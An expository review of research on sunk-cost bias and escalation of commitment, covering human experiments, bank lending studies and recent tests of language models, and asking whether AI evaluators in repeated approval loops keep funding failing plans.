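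Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, redesigned the task to meet the standards of experimental economics. They varied whether participants had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a gain or a loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. This supports the idea that responsibility and losses matter in combination, but not that people generally put more money into whatever is failing.

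### How large the effect is

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 effect sizes from research between 1976 and 2013 and found an average of *d* = 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). At this size, a typical person with a large sunk cost is more inclined to continue than about 69 percent of people with a small one or none.

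Roth and colleagues separate decisions about whether to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about whether to put more money into an unfinished project. Decisions in an approval loop are of the second kind. The average effect was 0.58 for the first kind and 0.44 for the second, but the difference was not significant.

The 100 results behind these averages vary widely, and chance differences between samples can account for only about 7 percent of the variation. Garland (1990) found that people's willingness to fund a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. But in a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007), where players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at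 different prices and found no evidence that those that paid more used it more.

Roth and colleagues looked for study features that might explain the variation. When people decided whether to use something they had bought, the effect was weaker if more time had passed since they paid, as in the theatre experiment. For unfinished projects, the effect was stronger in the studies with the longest delays, so an old investment in plan A may still influence decisions about it. Familiarity with economics made no significant difference to either kind of decision, which agrees with Arkes and Blumer's result.

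The other major meta-analysis, by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), covers escalation more broadly, including the features of projects, people and organisations associated with it. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* reports that this review of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time.

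Both reviews depend largely on published work, and journals have tended to prefer positive results. To address this, Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 missing studies with an effect of zero to reduce their average to 0.2, conventionally a small effect. That makes it unlikely that the effect is an illusion, but gives little indication of how much the average is inflated. If there were one unpublished study with no effect for every published result, the true average would be about 0.25, half the reported figure. It would be lower still if some of the missing studies had found the opposite effect.

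The 2025 replications give some reason to suspect that published effects are inflated. Dhanda and colleagues also repeated two well-known studies of regret. One had found that people take more risks when they expect to learn a risky option's outcome even if they reject it. The other had found that people are less willing to withdraw from a bet when they placed it themselves and when they would learn what they had missed by withdrawing. Neither result replicated, in samples of 441 and 568 participants. A cautious conclusion from all this evidence is that sunk costs influence people on average, probably by less than half a standard deviation, but that the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular task.

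### Why people continue

Researchers disagree about why people continue, and the answer affects which evaluators and plans should cause concern. If Staw was right, people continue in order to justify their earlier choice. Someone who has chosen a failing course can avoid admitting the mistake by investing more, as if the choice had been sound. A manager who approved plan A would then favour it after bad results, but a colleague who had no part in the approval would not. Self-justification can't be the whole explanation, because the students who advised Acme Airlines had nothing to justify and most of them still wanted to finish the plane.

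Arkes and Blumer think the sunk-cost effect comes mainly from people's desire not to appear wasteful. In one of their questions, a printing company spends $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers it an advanced press for $10,000. The competitor's press is 50 percent faster than the one the company is using and costs about half as much to run. In the truck version, 49 of 64 students would accept the offer, but only 43 of 81 would in the press version. The comparison isn't perfect, because a company that has just doubled its printing speed may have less use for a further increase. But some of those who refused explained that they already had a good new press that had cost a lot of money.

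The students in this example turned down a good alternative because it would have made the earlier purchase of the first press look pointless. Nobody was considering putting more money into that press. An evaluator with the same aversion would be more reluctant to approve plan B when it replaces the work done under plan A than when it keeps that work in use. This reluctance wouldn't depend on who had approved plan A, as long as the evaluator knew how much had been spent on it.

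Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss equals its square root. Someone who is down 100 units feels a pain of 10. A bet with equal chances of winning or losing 36 would leave them down either 64 or 136, with a pain of 8 or about 11.7. The average is about 9.8, which is less than 10, so they accept the bet. Someone who has lost nothing would refuse it, because in prospect theory a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Arkes and Blumer mention a study of racetrack betting in which long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

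Abandoning a project turns a possible loss into a certain one, so an evaluator who feels that the company is behind will usually prefer to continue. But this is a preference for risk, not for the project itself. If the current plan, A, would reliably recover a little of the money and plan B was a long shot, the same evaluator should switch to B, whereas an evaluator who disliked waste would stay with A. The effect also depends on the evaluator's reference point. Someone who measures from the company's present position, as a newcomer might, has no earlier loss to win back.

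People may also continue a project because they like to finish things. The radar-blank plane was 90 percent complete, so its high approval might have had more to do with how little work was left than with the money already spent. *Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them* (Hoelzl and Loewenstein, 2005) cites three studies that varied spending and completion separately and found a robust effect of completion but no effect of sunk costs. Roth and colleagues' results are some evidence against this explanation. In decisions about unfinished projects, studies that failed to control for confounding factors tended to find smaller sunk-cost effects than studies that controlled for them, though the difference was only marginally significant.

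The distinction matters a great deal for plan A. An evaluator who values completion has a partly sensible bias, since a nearly finished plan usually costs less to finish. This evaluator would give no credit for spending that didn't bring the plan closer to completion, so would avoid the worst case in the two-plan example. But if the project measures progress by the share of its budget spent, wasted money looks like progress and the evaluator loses that protection.

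Bias can also enter earlier, when people judge the evidence. Schultze and colleagues tested this in four experiments at the University of Göttingen. Three of the experiments examined information search, and none found that people responsible for a failing decision look mainly for information that supports it. Responsible participants were as willing as others to look at information against reinvestment. Many researchers had believed in such a search bias, largely on the basis of a single study from 1987, which Schultze and colleagues repeated with a larger sample before improving on its design.

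The bias appeared when participants evaluated the information they had found. Those responsible for the original decision judged it in favour of reinvesting, which partly explained why they reinvested more. Schultze and colleagues argue that people can easily search fairly, by choosing equal numbers of items on each side, but find it harder to judge fairly, because they examine information that contradicts their opinion more closely and so find more faults in it. An evaluator with this bias might read every argument against plan A and still dismiss most of them as unreliable, so requiring each review to include contrary evidence would not be enough.

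### The reward for staying the course

Escalation may also persist because other people approve of it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested this in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Staying the Course*. They recruited 3,888 people and analysed data from 2,620 after excluding those who failed comprehension checks. In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive who learned that a competitor had launched a better product when their own was 90 percent developed. They rated an executive who finished the inferior product as having more integrity and goodwill than one who stopped (*d* of about 0.4 for both). The effect on perceived ability was smaller and not quite significant. Participants also rated the persistent executive as funnier, so part of the effect may be a general good impression.

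In the second experiment, participants learned whether another person had chosen to continue or stop in the same scenario, and could then send that person part of a small bonus. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent 60 percent of the bonus to people who had continued and 47 percent to people who had stopped. The recipients were fictitious, and the experimenters had assigned their choices at random.

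In the third experiment, participants made the choice themselves and then decided how much to return of any money they received. Those who continued the failing project returned 35 percent on average, compared with 31 percent for those who stopped. Trusting people who persist may therefore be reasonable, though the difference is small and the experiment can't show that persistence makes anyone more trustworthy.

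It doesn't follow that people escalate to gain trust. If they did, they should have continued more often when others could see their choice, but being observed made no detectable difference. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they follow them in private too, but the result is equally consistent with people escalating for other reasons and benefiting by accident.

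The findings also bear on Doody's argument that people honour sunk costs to look competent. Observers in the first experiment seemed to value constancy more than competence. In his doctoral dissertation, though, Umphres (2020) found that observers did rate people who continued after an investment as more competent, as well as warmer and more confident. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so observers weren't just rewarding boldness. A manager who cancels plan A may pay a real price in trust, even when the decision is right. (According to Georgetown University, Dorison and Ariella Kristal later found that a public pledge to change course under stated conditions can help.)

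This explanation suggests that an evaluator in an approval loop might favour plan A even when it works in private and has no reputation to protect. This could happen if the people who read its reports reward consistency when they decide which evaluators to keep.

### Quitting too early

The opposite mistake is to abandon a plan that is worth finishing. Hoelzl and Loewenstein illustrated this with a game. A bingo cage holds 99 brown marbles and one red marble worth $7. Each draw costs 10 cents, and the player doesn't put the marble back. After 20 unsuccessful practice draws, 80 marbles remain and the next draw has an expected return of 8.75 cents, slightly less than it costs. The expected return rises to 10 cents when 70 marbles remain and 14 cents when 50 remain. A player who has $5 after the practice draws and is willing to pay for up to 50 more can expect to finish with $5.91. Each failure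 raises the expected return of the next draw and is therefore a reason to continue, as in the search for a fault among ten modules.

Hoelzl and Loewenstein tested 84 pairs of people. Players continued longer when they knew they would learn what they had missed by stopping, and when another person could take over their game if they quit. Continuing was profitable in this game, so the prospect of regret encouraged better decisions. The same feeling could keep someone in a hopeless project, although the earlier regret study failed to replicate, so it is unclear how strong the effect is.

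Some experiments once counted as evidence of escalation show people giving up too soon. In one, participants paid a cent each time a counter advanced towards 500, and won $2 when it reached a number chosen at random. The original researchers described those who kept paying as trapped. Chip Heath pointed out in 1995 that each advance without a win made the next more likely to win, so if it made sense to start, it made sense to continue. In a similar task studied by Zikmund-Fisher (2004), most participants stopped too early. Baliga and Ely's participants made a similar mistake when they could see all the figures.

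Heath proposes that people set mental budgets and stop when total spending passes the amount they had set aside or the most they could get back. They escalate when they have set no budget or can't easily keep track of their spending. Suppose the company has spent its full budget of 10 units on plan A and needs 2 more to complete something worth 9. The future net value of A is 7, compared with 4 for plan B, so the company should finish A. An evaluator who compares the total cost of 12 with the value of 9 would cancel A, leaving the company 3 units worse off with B. This evaluator also gives weight to sunk costs, but against the incumbent plan. The same person might therefore escalate or quit too early, depending on whether the record shows a running total beside a budget.

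A manager's mistake on one project may also affect whether they escalate commitment to the next. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 302 managers who work on new products. Managers who had previously persisted with a failure expected to regret doing so again, which reduced escalation among those who were less concerned with avoiding losses. Managers who had previously abandoned a promising project expected to regret giving up another one, which increased escalation among those who were strongly motivated by gains.

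Nickel and colleagues note that premature abandonment is harder to measure than persistence with a failure. A company that wrongly continues a plan will eventually see it fail, but a company that wrongly cancels one may never discover the mistake unless a competitor succeeds with something similar. The history of an approval loop will therefore tend to make escalation look more common than premature quitting, even if evaluators make both mistakes equally often.

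## Whether escalation survives repeated decisions and a change of evaluator

Most of the experiments so far stop after one decision to continue. An approval loop repeats that decision, so the harm from escalation depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an unbiased evaluator would renew plan A half the time in each cycle, and the first rejection ends the plan. Plan A would then get one more renewal on average. If a bias raises the chance to 80 percent in every cycle, the average is four renewals. If the bias disappears after two cycles, the average is about 2.1. The company therefore spends about one extra cycle on plan A if the escalation is temporary, and three if it lasts.

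A temporary bias can have permanent results if spending brings the plan closer to completion. In the two-plan example, an unbiased evaluator drops plan A at 4 units of spending. If each cycle uses 2 units, one mistaken renewal raises the total to 6, at which point even the unbiased evaluator will finish A.

### From one decision to ten

Staw and Fox (1977) extended the escalation experiment to three successive decisions. Participants invested heavily in the failing venture right after the first bad news, less after further bad results, and then significantly more at the third decision than at the second. Three decisions are too few to show whether escalation would eventually grow or fade.

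McCain (1986) gave 100 business students a longer series of ten financial decisions. They escalated at first and then withdrew. This result is more reassuring because it suggests people eventually respond to repeated failure.

Some of the early reinvestment in such experiments may not be a mistake. Suppose a good plan has a bad cycle 30 percent of the time, a failing plan has one 80 percent of the time, and an evaluator begins 80 percent sure that plan A is good. The evaluator should still be 60 percent sure after one bad cycle, 36 percent sure after two, and about 17 percent sure after three. An unbiased evaluator who wants better than even odds would renew the plan once and then withdraw, which would look like brief escalation to an observer. The recovery in Staw and Fox's third round is harder to explain this way.

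McCain's students could also learn from failure because each of them saw every failure. If a fresh session receives a record of only the latest result, a language model is always in the position of the evaluator who has seen one bad cycle and is still 60 percent sure.

### The case for a new decision maker

If people escalate to justify their own earlier choice, the remedy is to let someone else make the next choice. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) calls this the most widely accepted prescription against escalation. Staw's original experiment seemed to support it, because students who had inherited a failing division gave it much less money than students who had chosen it.

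Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, and Dhanda and colleagues have each since repeated that experiment. In Dhanda and colleagues' replication, replacing the decision maker would have moved only about 7 percent of the new money away from the failing division.

Changing the evaluator also has drawbacks. *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?* (Loh, Coyte and Cheng, 2019) cites research by Brüggen and Luft which found that having different people make the first investment decision and the later funding decision can lead to lower cost estimates at the start. Underestimating the cost is one way a proposer can get plan A past the point where it is worth finishing. The paper also cites a study by Boulding and colleagues in which keeping the same decision maker helped when the investment was analysed as a series of options. One possible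 reason is that whoever approved a trial remembers which result was supposed to end it.

### Newcomers who liked the plan already

A new decision maker may have no past decision to justify and still think the plan was a good idea. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that preference accounts for the whole responsibility effect, the tendency of people to escalate more when they made the original choice. In two experiments, responsible participants favoured the chosen option more strongly, and those who favoured it reinvested more and persisted longer. After the researchers controlled for preference, responsibility had no further effect. Newcomers who preferred the chosen option escalated about as much as the people who had chosen it.

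Differences of opinion among evaluators can look like self-justification. Suppose that after bad news, evaluators who preferred plan A renew it 80 percent of the time, and those who preferred plan B renew it 40 percent of the time. Everyone who originally chose plan A preferred it, so they renew it 80 percent of the time. If newcomers are evenly divided between the two preferences, they renew it 60 percent of the time. Comparing the original choosers with the newcomers gives a responsibility effect of 20 percentage points, although nobody is justifying an earlier choice. Replacing the manager with a colleague who also preferred plan A would not change the renewal rate.

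In a company, people who take over a project probably support it more often than they oppose it. A departing manager often has a say in who takes over, and the obvious candidates already work on the project and believe in it. The experiments assign inherited decisions without regard to who agrees with them, so they may overstate how much a change of manager reduces escalation in practice.

The preference explanation also affects what counts as momentum. An evaluator with a fixed preference for plan A would also approve it as a new proposal, or if someone else had handed it over half-finished. The plan's history does not raise its chance of approval, so it has no momentum with this evaluator, even though the evaluator may renew it long after it has started to fail. Momentum arises only if the earlier approval changed something, for instance if choosing plan A made the manager like it more.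 The experiments at Göttingen, in which people responsible for a decision judged new information in its favour, are compatible with either possibility.

### Escalating on a predecessor's behalf

Gunia and colleagues tested whether people will justify a decision that somebody else made. They expected this when the second decision maker felt psychologically connected to the first. Their example is Lyndon Johnson, who inherited John Kennedy's commitment of 16,000 troops to Vietnam and had raised it to 537,000 near the end of his administration. They acknowledge that many other things contributed to that increase, so they ran experiments.

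In the first study, 55 students read that an earlier participant had invested $5 million in one of two divisions, which had then done worse than the other. Half of them had to imagine what that person had thought and felt, and the rest had to stay objective. All the students then divided another $10 million between the divisions. Those who had imagined the earlier participant's perspective gave the failing division an average of $5.29 million, compared with $3.87 million from the others (*d* = 0.58). Their split was close to even, so they mostly failed to move money away from the failing division rather than strongly favoring it.

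The second experiment separated the perspective-taking from the decision. Its 54 participants wrote about a day in the life of a student, and half were told to take his perspective. They then learned that he was a hiring manager whose chosen candidate had performed badly, and they set that employee's pay rise and extra holiday. Those who had taken the manager's perspective were more generous (*d* = 0.59). The comparison group was not told to be objective, which answers one doubt about the first experiment. But imagining another person's day may have made people kinder to everyone in the story.

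The last experiment used 33 economics majors, who had presumably learned to ignore sunk costs. Some wrote about working with others and some about working alone. They then faced the same investment decision as in the first experiment, knowing nothing about the person who had made the earlier choice. Those who had written about teamwork gave the failing division $5.45 million, and the others gave it $3.33 million (*d* = 0.96). The teamwork group also felt worse about themselves after seeing the results, and this difference statistically explained part of the extra investment. Their average was exactly at the neutral midpoint of the five-point scale, however, so they did not feel bad about themselves.

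Together these experiments had 142 participants. Samples this small give a significant result only when the measured difference is large, so the true effects are probably smaller than the reported ones. The experiments show that changing the decision maker can fail to stop escalation, but they are too small to estimate reliably how often it fails.

Loh and colleagues found a related problem among reviewers. Participants played consultants, either from the same organisation or from outside, who were reviewing a project that was doing badly and that its manager had decided to continue. Some were asked only to check that the project had followed procedure, while others were also asked to report any concerns to top management. Asking for concerns had no effect on the outsiders, but it made the insiders less inclined to disagree with the manager and less willing to speak up. Loh and colleagues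 think the explicit request made insiders see the task as a conflict with a colleague. If they are right, a company that asks an internal reviewer for frank criticism may get less of it than if it had not asked.

### New officers at the bank

Bank lending is a good place to look for escalation outside the laboratory, because banks repeatedly decide whether to keep supporting bad loans and record what they decide. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior managers left, banks increased their provisions for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that the banks were simply dismissing managers whose loans had gone bad.

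However, the new managers may not have judged the loans more honestly. A new chief executive has a reason to declare losses early, while people will still blame the predecessor, because later results will then look better. Accountants call this practice a "big bath". It would produce the same rise in write-offs even if some of the loans deserved more time.

Evidence from India helps with part of this problem, because chief executives of government-controlled banks there have to retire at 60, so the date of a change does not depend on the bank's performance. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, found that incoming chief executives set aside more for future bad loans and reduced lending. They also found that bank share prices fell afterwards, so investors at least did not treat the new caution as good news.

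Tantri (2025), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, studied how new chief executives treated weak borrowers. During the global financial crisis, 11 of the 27 government-controlled banks changed chief executive because of a retirement rule. The central bank let banks ease the terms of troubled loans without counting them as bad, which made it easy to keep failing firms alive. Tantri examined large company loans, for which the chief executive typically gives final approval. He classed a borrower as low quality if its earnings had not covered its interest payments in the year before the crisis.

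Banks with a new chief executive were 1.1 percentage points less likely to lend to such a firm in a given quarter, a fall of 28.9 percent. They were also 29.6 percent less likely to ease the terms of its existing loans. Two other results suggest this was better judgement and not just caution. When the central bank later audited the loans, the gap between the losses banks had provided for and the losses auditors expected was larger at banks that had kept their executives. Firms that borrowed from banks with new executives also later increased their investment more than firms that borrowed from banks that had kept theirs.

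Tantri attributes the difference to incentives. An executive who made a loan before the crisis can postpone the loss until someone else is in charge, which protects the bank's reported profits and therefore the executive's chance of a good job after retirement. A new executive who postpones the loss will probably still be there when it arrives. If this explanation is right, new executives should behave like old ones when their incentives are the same. Tantri found evidence for this both in normal times and at banks so short of capital that admitting losses could threaten their survival.

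An expected change of evaluator can affect ratings before it takes place. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to move loan officers to new borrowers after about three years. Each month, officers rated how likely their borrowers were to repay, on a five-grade scale with 1 the safest. Over the first two years with a borrower, the ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same firms. In the third year, as the handover approached, the optimism disappeared. By the end of that year, the default rates of the two grades differed by 28 percentage points.

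The officers had good reason to hide bad news. Downgrading a firm in the third year reduced the number of firms an officer managed by 15 percent, while downgrading one in the first six months did no harm. But having a successor expose the problem was two to four times worse for an officer's career than reporting it first, so officers reported problems before the handover. The prospect of a successor was enough to make them more accurate in the third year, since even those who ended up keeping their borrowers improved.

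A handover triggered by bad news can discourage people from reporting it. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that responded to riskier loans with closer monitoring or a change of decision maker. These measures reduced escalation, but the threat of them made officers reluctant to put a borrower in a riskier category. In the Argentine bank, handovers were tied to the third anniversary, which an officer could not avoid by reporting that all was well.

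### How Shoreham ended

Escalation at the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York continued for decades. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Ross and Staw (1993) report in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* that the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years and that the plant never began operation.

The final cost was more than 65 times the first estimate, so the company must have decided many times to continue after learning that the previous forecast was wrong. Some of these decisions may have been sound, since a nearly complete power station can be worth finishing. But when the estimate keeps rising, a company can spend for years without getting much closer to completion.

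The company finally abandoned the plant under an agreement it negotiated with New York State. Ross and Staw used the case to develop a theory of how escalation in organisations ends. Here, ending it required a bargain with an outside party that had its own interests and enough power to make the company negotiate. Participants in laboratory experiments withdraw by writing a smaller number on a form, which may be why ten decisions were enough for McCain's students to do so.

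Researchers chose Shoreham because it was extreme, so it can't show how common such cases are. It does show that escalation in an organisation can last far longer than it did in the experiments. An approval loop that stops after a few bad cycles in a test might run for longer once contracts, customers and other teams depend on the plan.

### A fresh copy of the same model

All this evidence comes from people and organisations, so applying it to AI evaluators is an inference. It is still useful to ask which human causes would remain if a company replaced its evaluator each cycle with a fresh copy of the same language model.

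Self-justification should mostly disappear. The new copy made no earlier decision and remembers none, although the record may describe the decision as its own. Researchers have measured how such labels affect AI agents. The career incentives of bankers should disappear too. The Argentine bank also had an algorithm that rated borrowers using verifiable information such as cash flow and debt, and its ratings showed no systematic change in the third year. Like that algorithm, a language model has no portfolio of borrowers to lose, but it has much more room for judgement, so the comparison is only suggestive.

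A fresh copy of the model keeps the preference because it has the same weights. It is like a newcomer who agreed with the decision from the start, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that such newcomers escalate about as much as the people they replace.

A fresh copy of a model may not make the same choice as the original, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In the earlier example, evaluators who originally preferred A renew it 80 percent of the time, and the others renew it 40 percent of the time. If a fresh copy would have made the same original choice nine times out of ten, the chance of renewal falls only from 80 to 76 percent. With an evaluator equally likely to have preferred either plan, it falls to 60 percent. For a model from another company, the chance is somewhere between 60 and 76 percent, and closer to 76 if its training gave it similar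 preferences.

Gunia and colleagues' results suggest another way escalation might return. A fresh session often begins with notes from the previous one and an instruction to carry on its work. For a person, this would be close to being told to take the predecessor's perspective, and it might encourage the same loyalty. The human experiments can't establish whether a language model responds similarly. Gunia and colleagues' explanation relied partly on people feeling worse about themselves when a predecessor's choice fails, and nobody has shown that a model feels this.

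The Argentine loan officers reported problems because their successors were likely to find them. A fresh copy is also a poor substitute for such a successor, because it will probably overlook the same flaws in plan A as the copy before it.

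## What experiments with language models show

Researchers have tested language models for escalation in two main ways. Some give a model a written scenario, often one that psychologists first used on people, and ask for a decision. Others have a model work as an agent and vary the record of earlier work it starts from. A model that decides alone in a written scenario usually shows little or no sunk-cost effect. But when an agent starts from a record of unproductive work, most models become somewhat less likely to change course, and who did the work makes no clear difference.

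### A model in the place of Staw's students

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's investment experiment for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. Their four studies had 6,500 trials in total. The first study kept Staw's two investments of $10 million and $20 million. The model made both investments in half of the trials, and in the other half it made only the second, after a predecessor had made the first.

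After bad results, the model gave the division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases. Staw's students had given $13.07 million to the failing division when they had chosen it themselves. In the 500 trials where the model's own choice had failed, the model never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

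The model was therefore slightly harder on its own mistakes than on a predecessor's, the opposite of the responsibility effect. The difference (*d* = 0.54) seems as large as the effect in people only because the model's answers varied so little from trial to trial. It was less than 3 percent of the budget. The prompts may also explain the difference, because they varied in more than who had made the first decision. In the responsible condition, the prompts included a warning that senior managers were watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. The model that inherited the choice received no such warning.

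The model may also have recognised Staw's experiment and known which answer counts as the mistake. Descriptions of the experiment are easy to find in the text on which models train, and the prompts kept its dates for the two investments, 1967 and 1972.

### An adviser and a pair of investors

In the second study by Barkett and colleagues, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. The vice president then proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. When the division had failed and the vice president proposed to reinvest in it, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials.

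It is hard to read that result as a firm rejection of escalation, because the model's other answers were almost all bad advice. It supported leaving a successful division in 86 percent of trials and reinvesting in one in 6 percent, and it supported leaving a failing division in only 13 percent.

The figures may instead measure how often the model favoured the original division, whatever the vice president proposed. Barkett and colleagues label all four as support for escalation and combine them into an overall rate of 26 percent, which fits this reading. The model would then have favoured a successful division in 86 percent of trials when the vice president wanted to leave it, but in only 6 percent when the vice president wanted to stay. The model's advice makes little sense on either reading, so the study is weak evidence for or against escalation.

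In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had failed after the first investment. Barkett and colleagues report that the pairs escalated in 46.2 percent of the 249 trials in which one copy was a vice president with the sole power to decide and the other was an assistant. In the 251 trials in which the two were peers who decided together, they escalated 99.2 percent of the time. The lone investor never gave its failing division even half of the money, so a short discussion between peers would have reversed an almost certain withdrawal.

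The allocations reported for the same trials don't support this. The consumer division's average share of the money is listed as 0.462 under the hierarchy, 0.992 among peers and 0.487 over all trials. But the two groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average must be about halfway between theirs, at 0.728. The two group figures are also identical to the escalation rates, so someone may have copied the rates into the wrong column.

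The overall average of 0.487 would make sense if the consumer division was the failing one in about half of the trials. If it was always the failing one, the results contradict each other, because the two divisions' shares differed by $12.7 million on average. Given that difference and the overall average, at least a third of the pairs must have favoured the industrial division, but the escalation rates allow at most 27 percent. The paper's discussion also describes the first three studies as rational decision-making, which can't be true of a group that escalated 99.2 percent of the time.

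The study's question is still a good one, because many planning systems have models discuss a proposal before anyone approves it. But the 99.2 percent figure needs a replication that reports how much each pair gave to the failing division.

### A persona with reasons to continue

In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years, though it had been declining while a rival division gained ground. The executive had stock options that depended on the failing division, was worried about reputation and job security, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college fees to pay. The prompt asked the model to divide $50 million between the two divisions. The model gave the failing division 69 percent on average, and at least 60 percent in more than 97 percent of trials.

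Barkett and colleagues had no control group. They compared the result with an even split, but nothing suggests that the model would have split the money evenly without the persona. To measure the persona's effect, they would have had to give the model the same financial information without the biography. They would also have had to vary the biography's parts separately, because years of support, stock options and family expenses are very different reasons to continue.

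The stock options are a particular problem because an executive who will personally gain from the failing division has a selfish reason to fund it, even with no attachment to past spending. The model may have correctly predicted what such an executive would do. This conflict of interest, like that of the bank executives who postponed losses until after they retired, can produce escalation without a sunk-cost effect.

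The study shows that the same model can withdraw from a failing division under one prompt and favour it heavily under another. This is a reason to be cautious with records that describe the evaluator as a long-standing champion of plan A. Few pipelines would mention a divorce, as the study's prompt did, but a system prompt might well tell an evaluator that it leads the migration and is responsible for its success.

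### Scenarios that produced no effect

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of them. It seemed likely at the time that language models had picked up most human biases from their training data, but later work on sunk costs fits that view less well.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The model read about a project with poor prospects and decided whether to continue it. Bose measured how much the rate of continuing changed when the description included a sentence about money already invested. The twelve test conditions varied whether the scenario came from a textbook or was invented, whether the prompt named the effect, and whether the model had an agreeable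 persona, a sceptical one or none. The sentence made no difference to the rate in nine conditions and changed it by less than 2 percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

This design partly addresses the worry that the model recognized the problem. If the model had only learned the right answer to the textbook version, the invented projects might have produced a different result. Naming the sunk-cost effect made almost no difference, though it could have prompted the model to act the effect out, as happened in another of Bose's experiments. In that experiment, other speakers all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt announced a replication of a famous conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B went along with them 83 percent of the time, but it never did so without the announcement.

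But the test was easy, because the prompts said outright that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. People often continue even in such cases, as Arkes and Blumer found with their radar-blank plane scenario, so the result does show a difference between this model and people. It doesn't show that the model would ignore sunk costs when two plans are close in merit. The biased evaluator in the two-plan example would also have passed a test in which plan B was clearly better.

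Bose tested for sunk-cost effects in only one model, but cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found them weak or negligible in eight others.

A model with no direct sunk-cost effect might still escalate because of how it treats losses. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on sixteen classic questions about preferences and beliefs. None was about sunk costs, but one tested the attitude to losses that prospect theory uses to explain escalation. In its first part, the model was given a hypothetical $1,000 and chose between gaining another $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. In the second, it was given a hypothetical $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The two choices lead to the same final amounts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

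In all 100 of their responses, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did what most people do, while Llama 3 70B never did. An evaluator that responds like the first three models might prefer to continue plan A if the record presents cancellation as a certain loss.

Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about beliefs. If this pattern still holds, an evaluator might read the evidence about plan A correctly and still choose badly, but the newest of these models dates from 2024, and current models may behave differently. Telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers a little more rational. On the prospect-theory questions, however, adding a summary of known human mistakes and a warning to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29 percent.

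### Holding on to a goal for 300 rounds

All of these scenarios end after one or two decisions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer test of persistence, a fishing game from an earlier study of people. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers a quantity of each animal, and the player accepts one of the three offers. Choosing the animal already in the net adds to the catch, while choosing a different one empties the net first. A full net scores a point, and the player starts again.

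The offers drift from round to round and sometimes jump. A player filling a net with crabs may suddenly see a much better offer of fish. Whether to switch depends on how full the net is, because a nearly full net needs few more crabs. Molinaro and colleagues calculated the value of switching in each position and estimated the value at which a player was equally likely to switch or stay. This indifference point is zero for a perfect player and positive for one who holds on too long.

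| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched too rarely for the calculation. It kept the same animal throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched once in each of the other 10. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily and filled about half as many nets as people did.

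Most of these models therefore persisted too long even after the calculation allowed for the progress they would lose. That makes the game closer to a real planning decision than the written scenarios are, but it still can't show that sunk costs were the cause. A model might misjudge how quickly the offers change, or just repeat its last answer. To test this, Molinaro and colleagues could have started some games with a half-full net that the player had done nothing to fill. If a model held on just as long in those games, something other than sunk costs would be causing it to persist.

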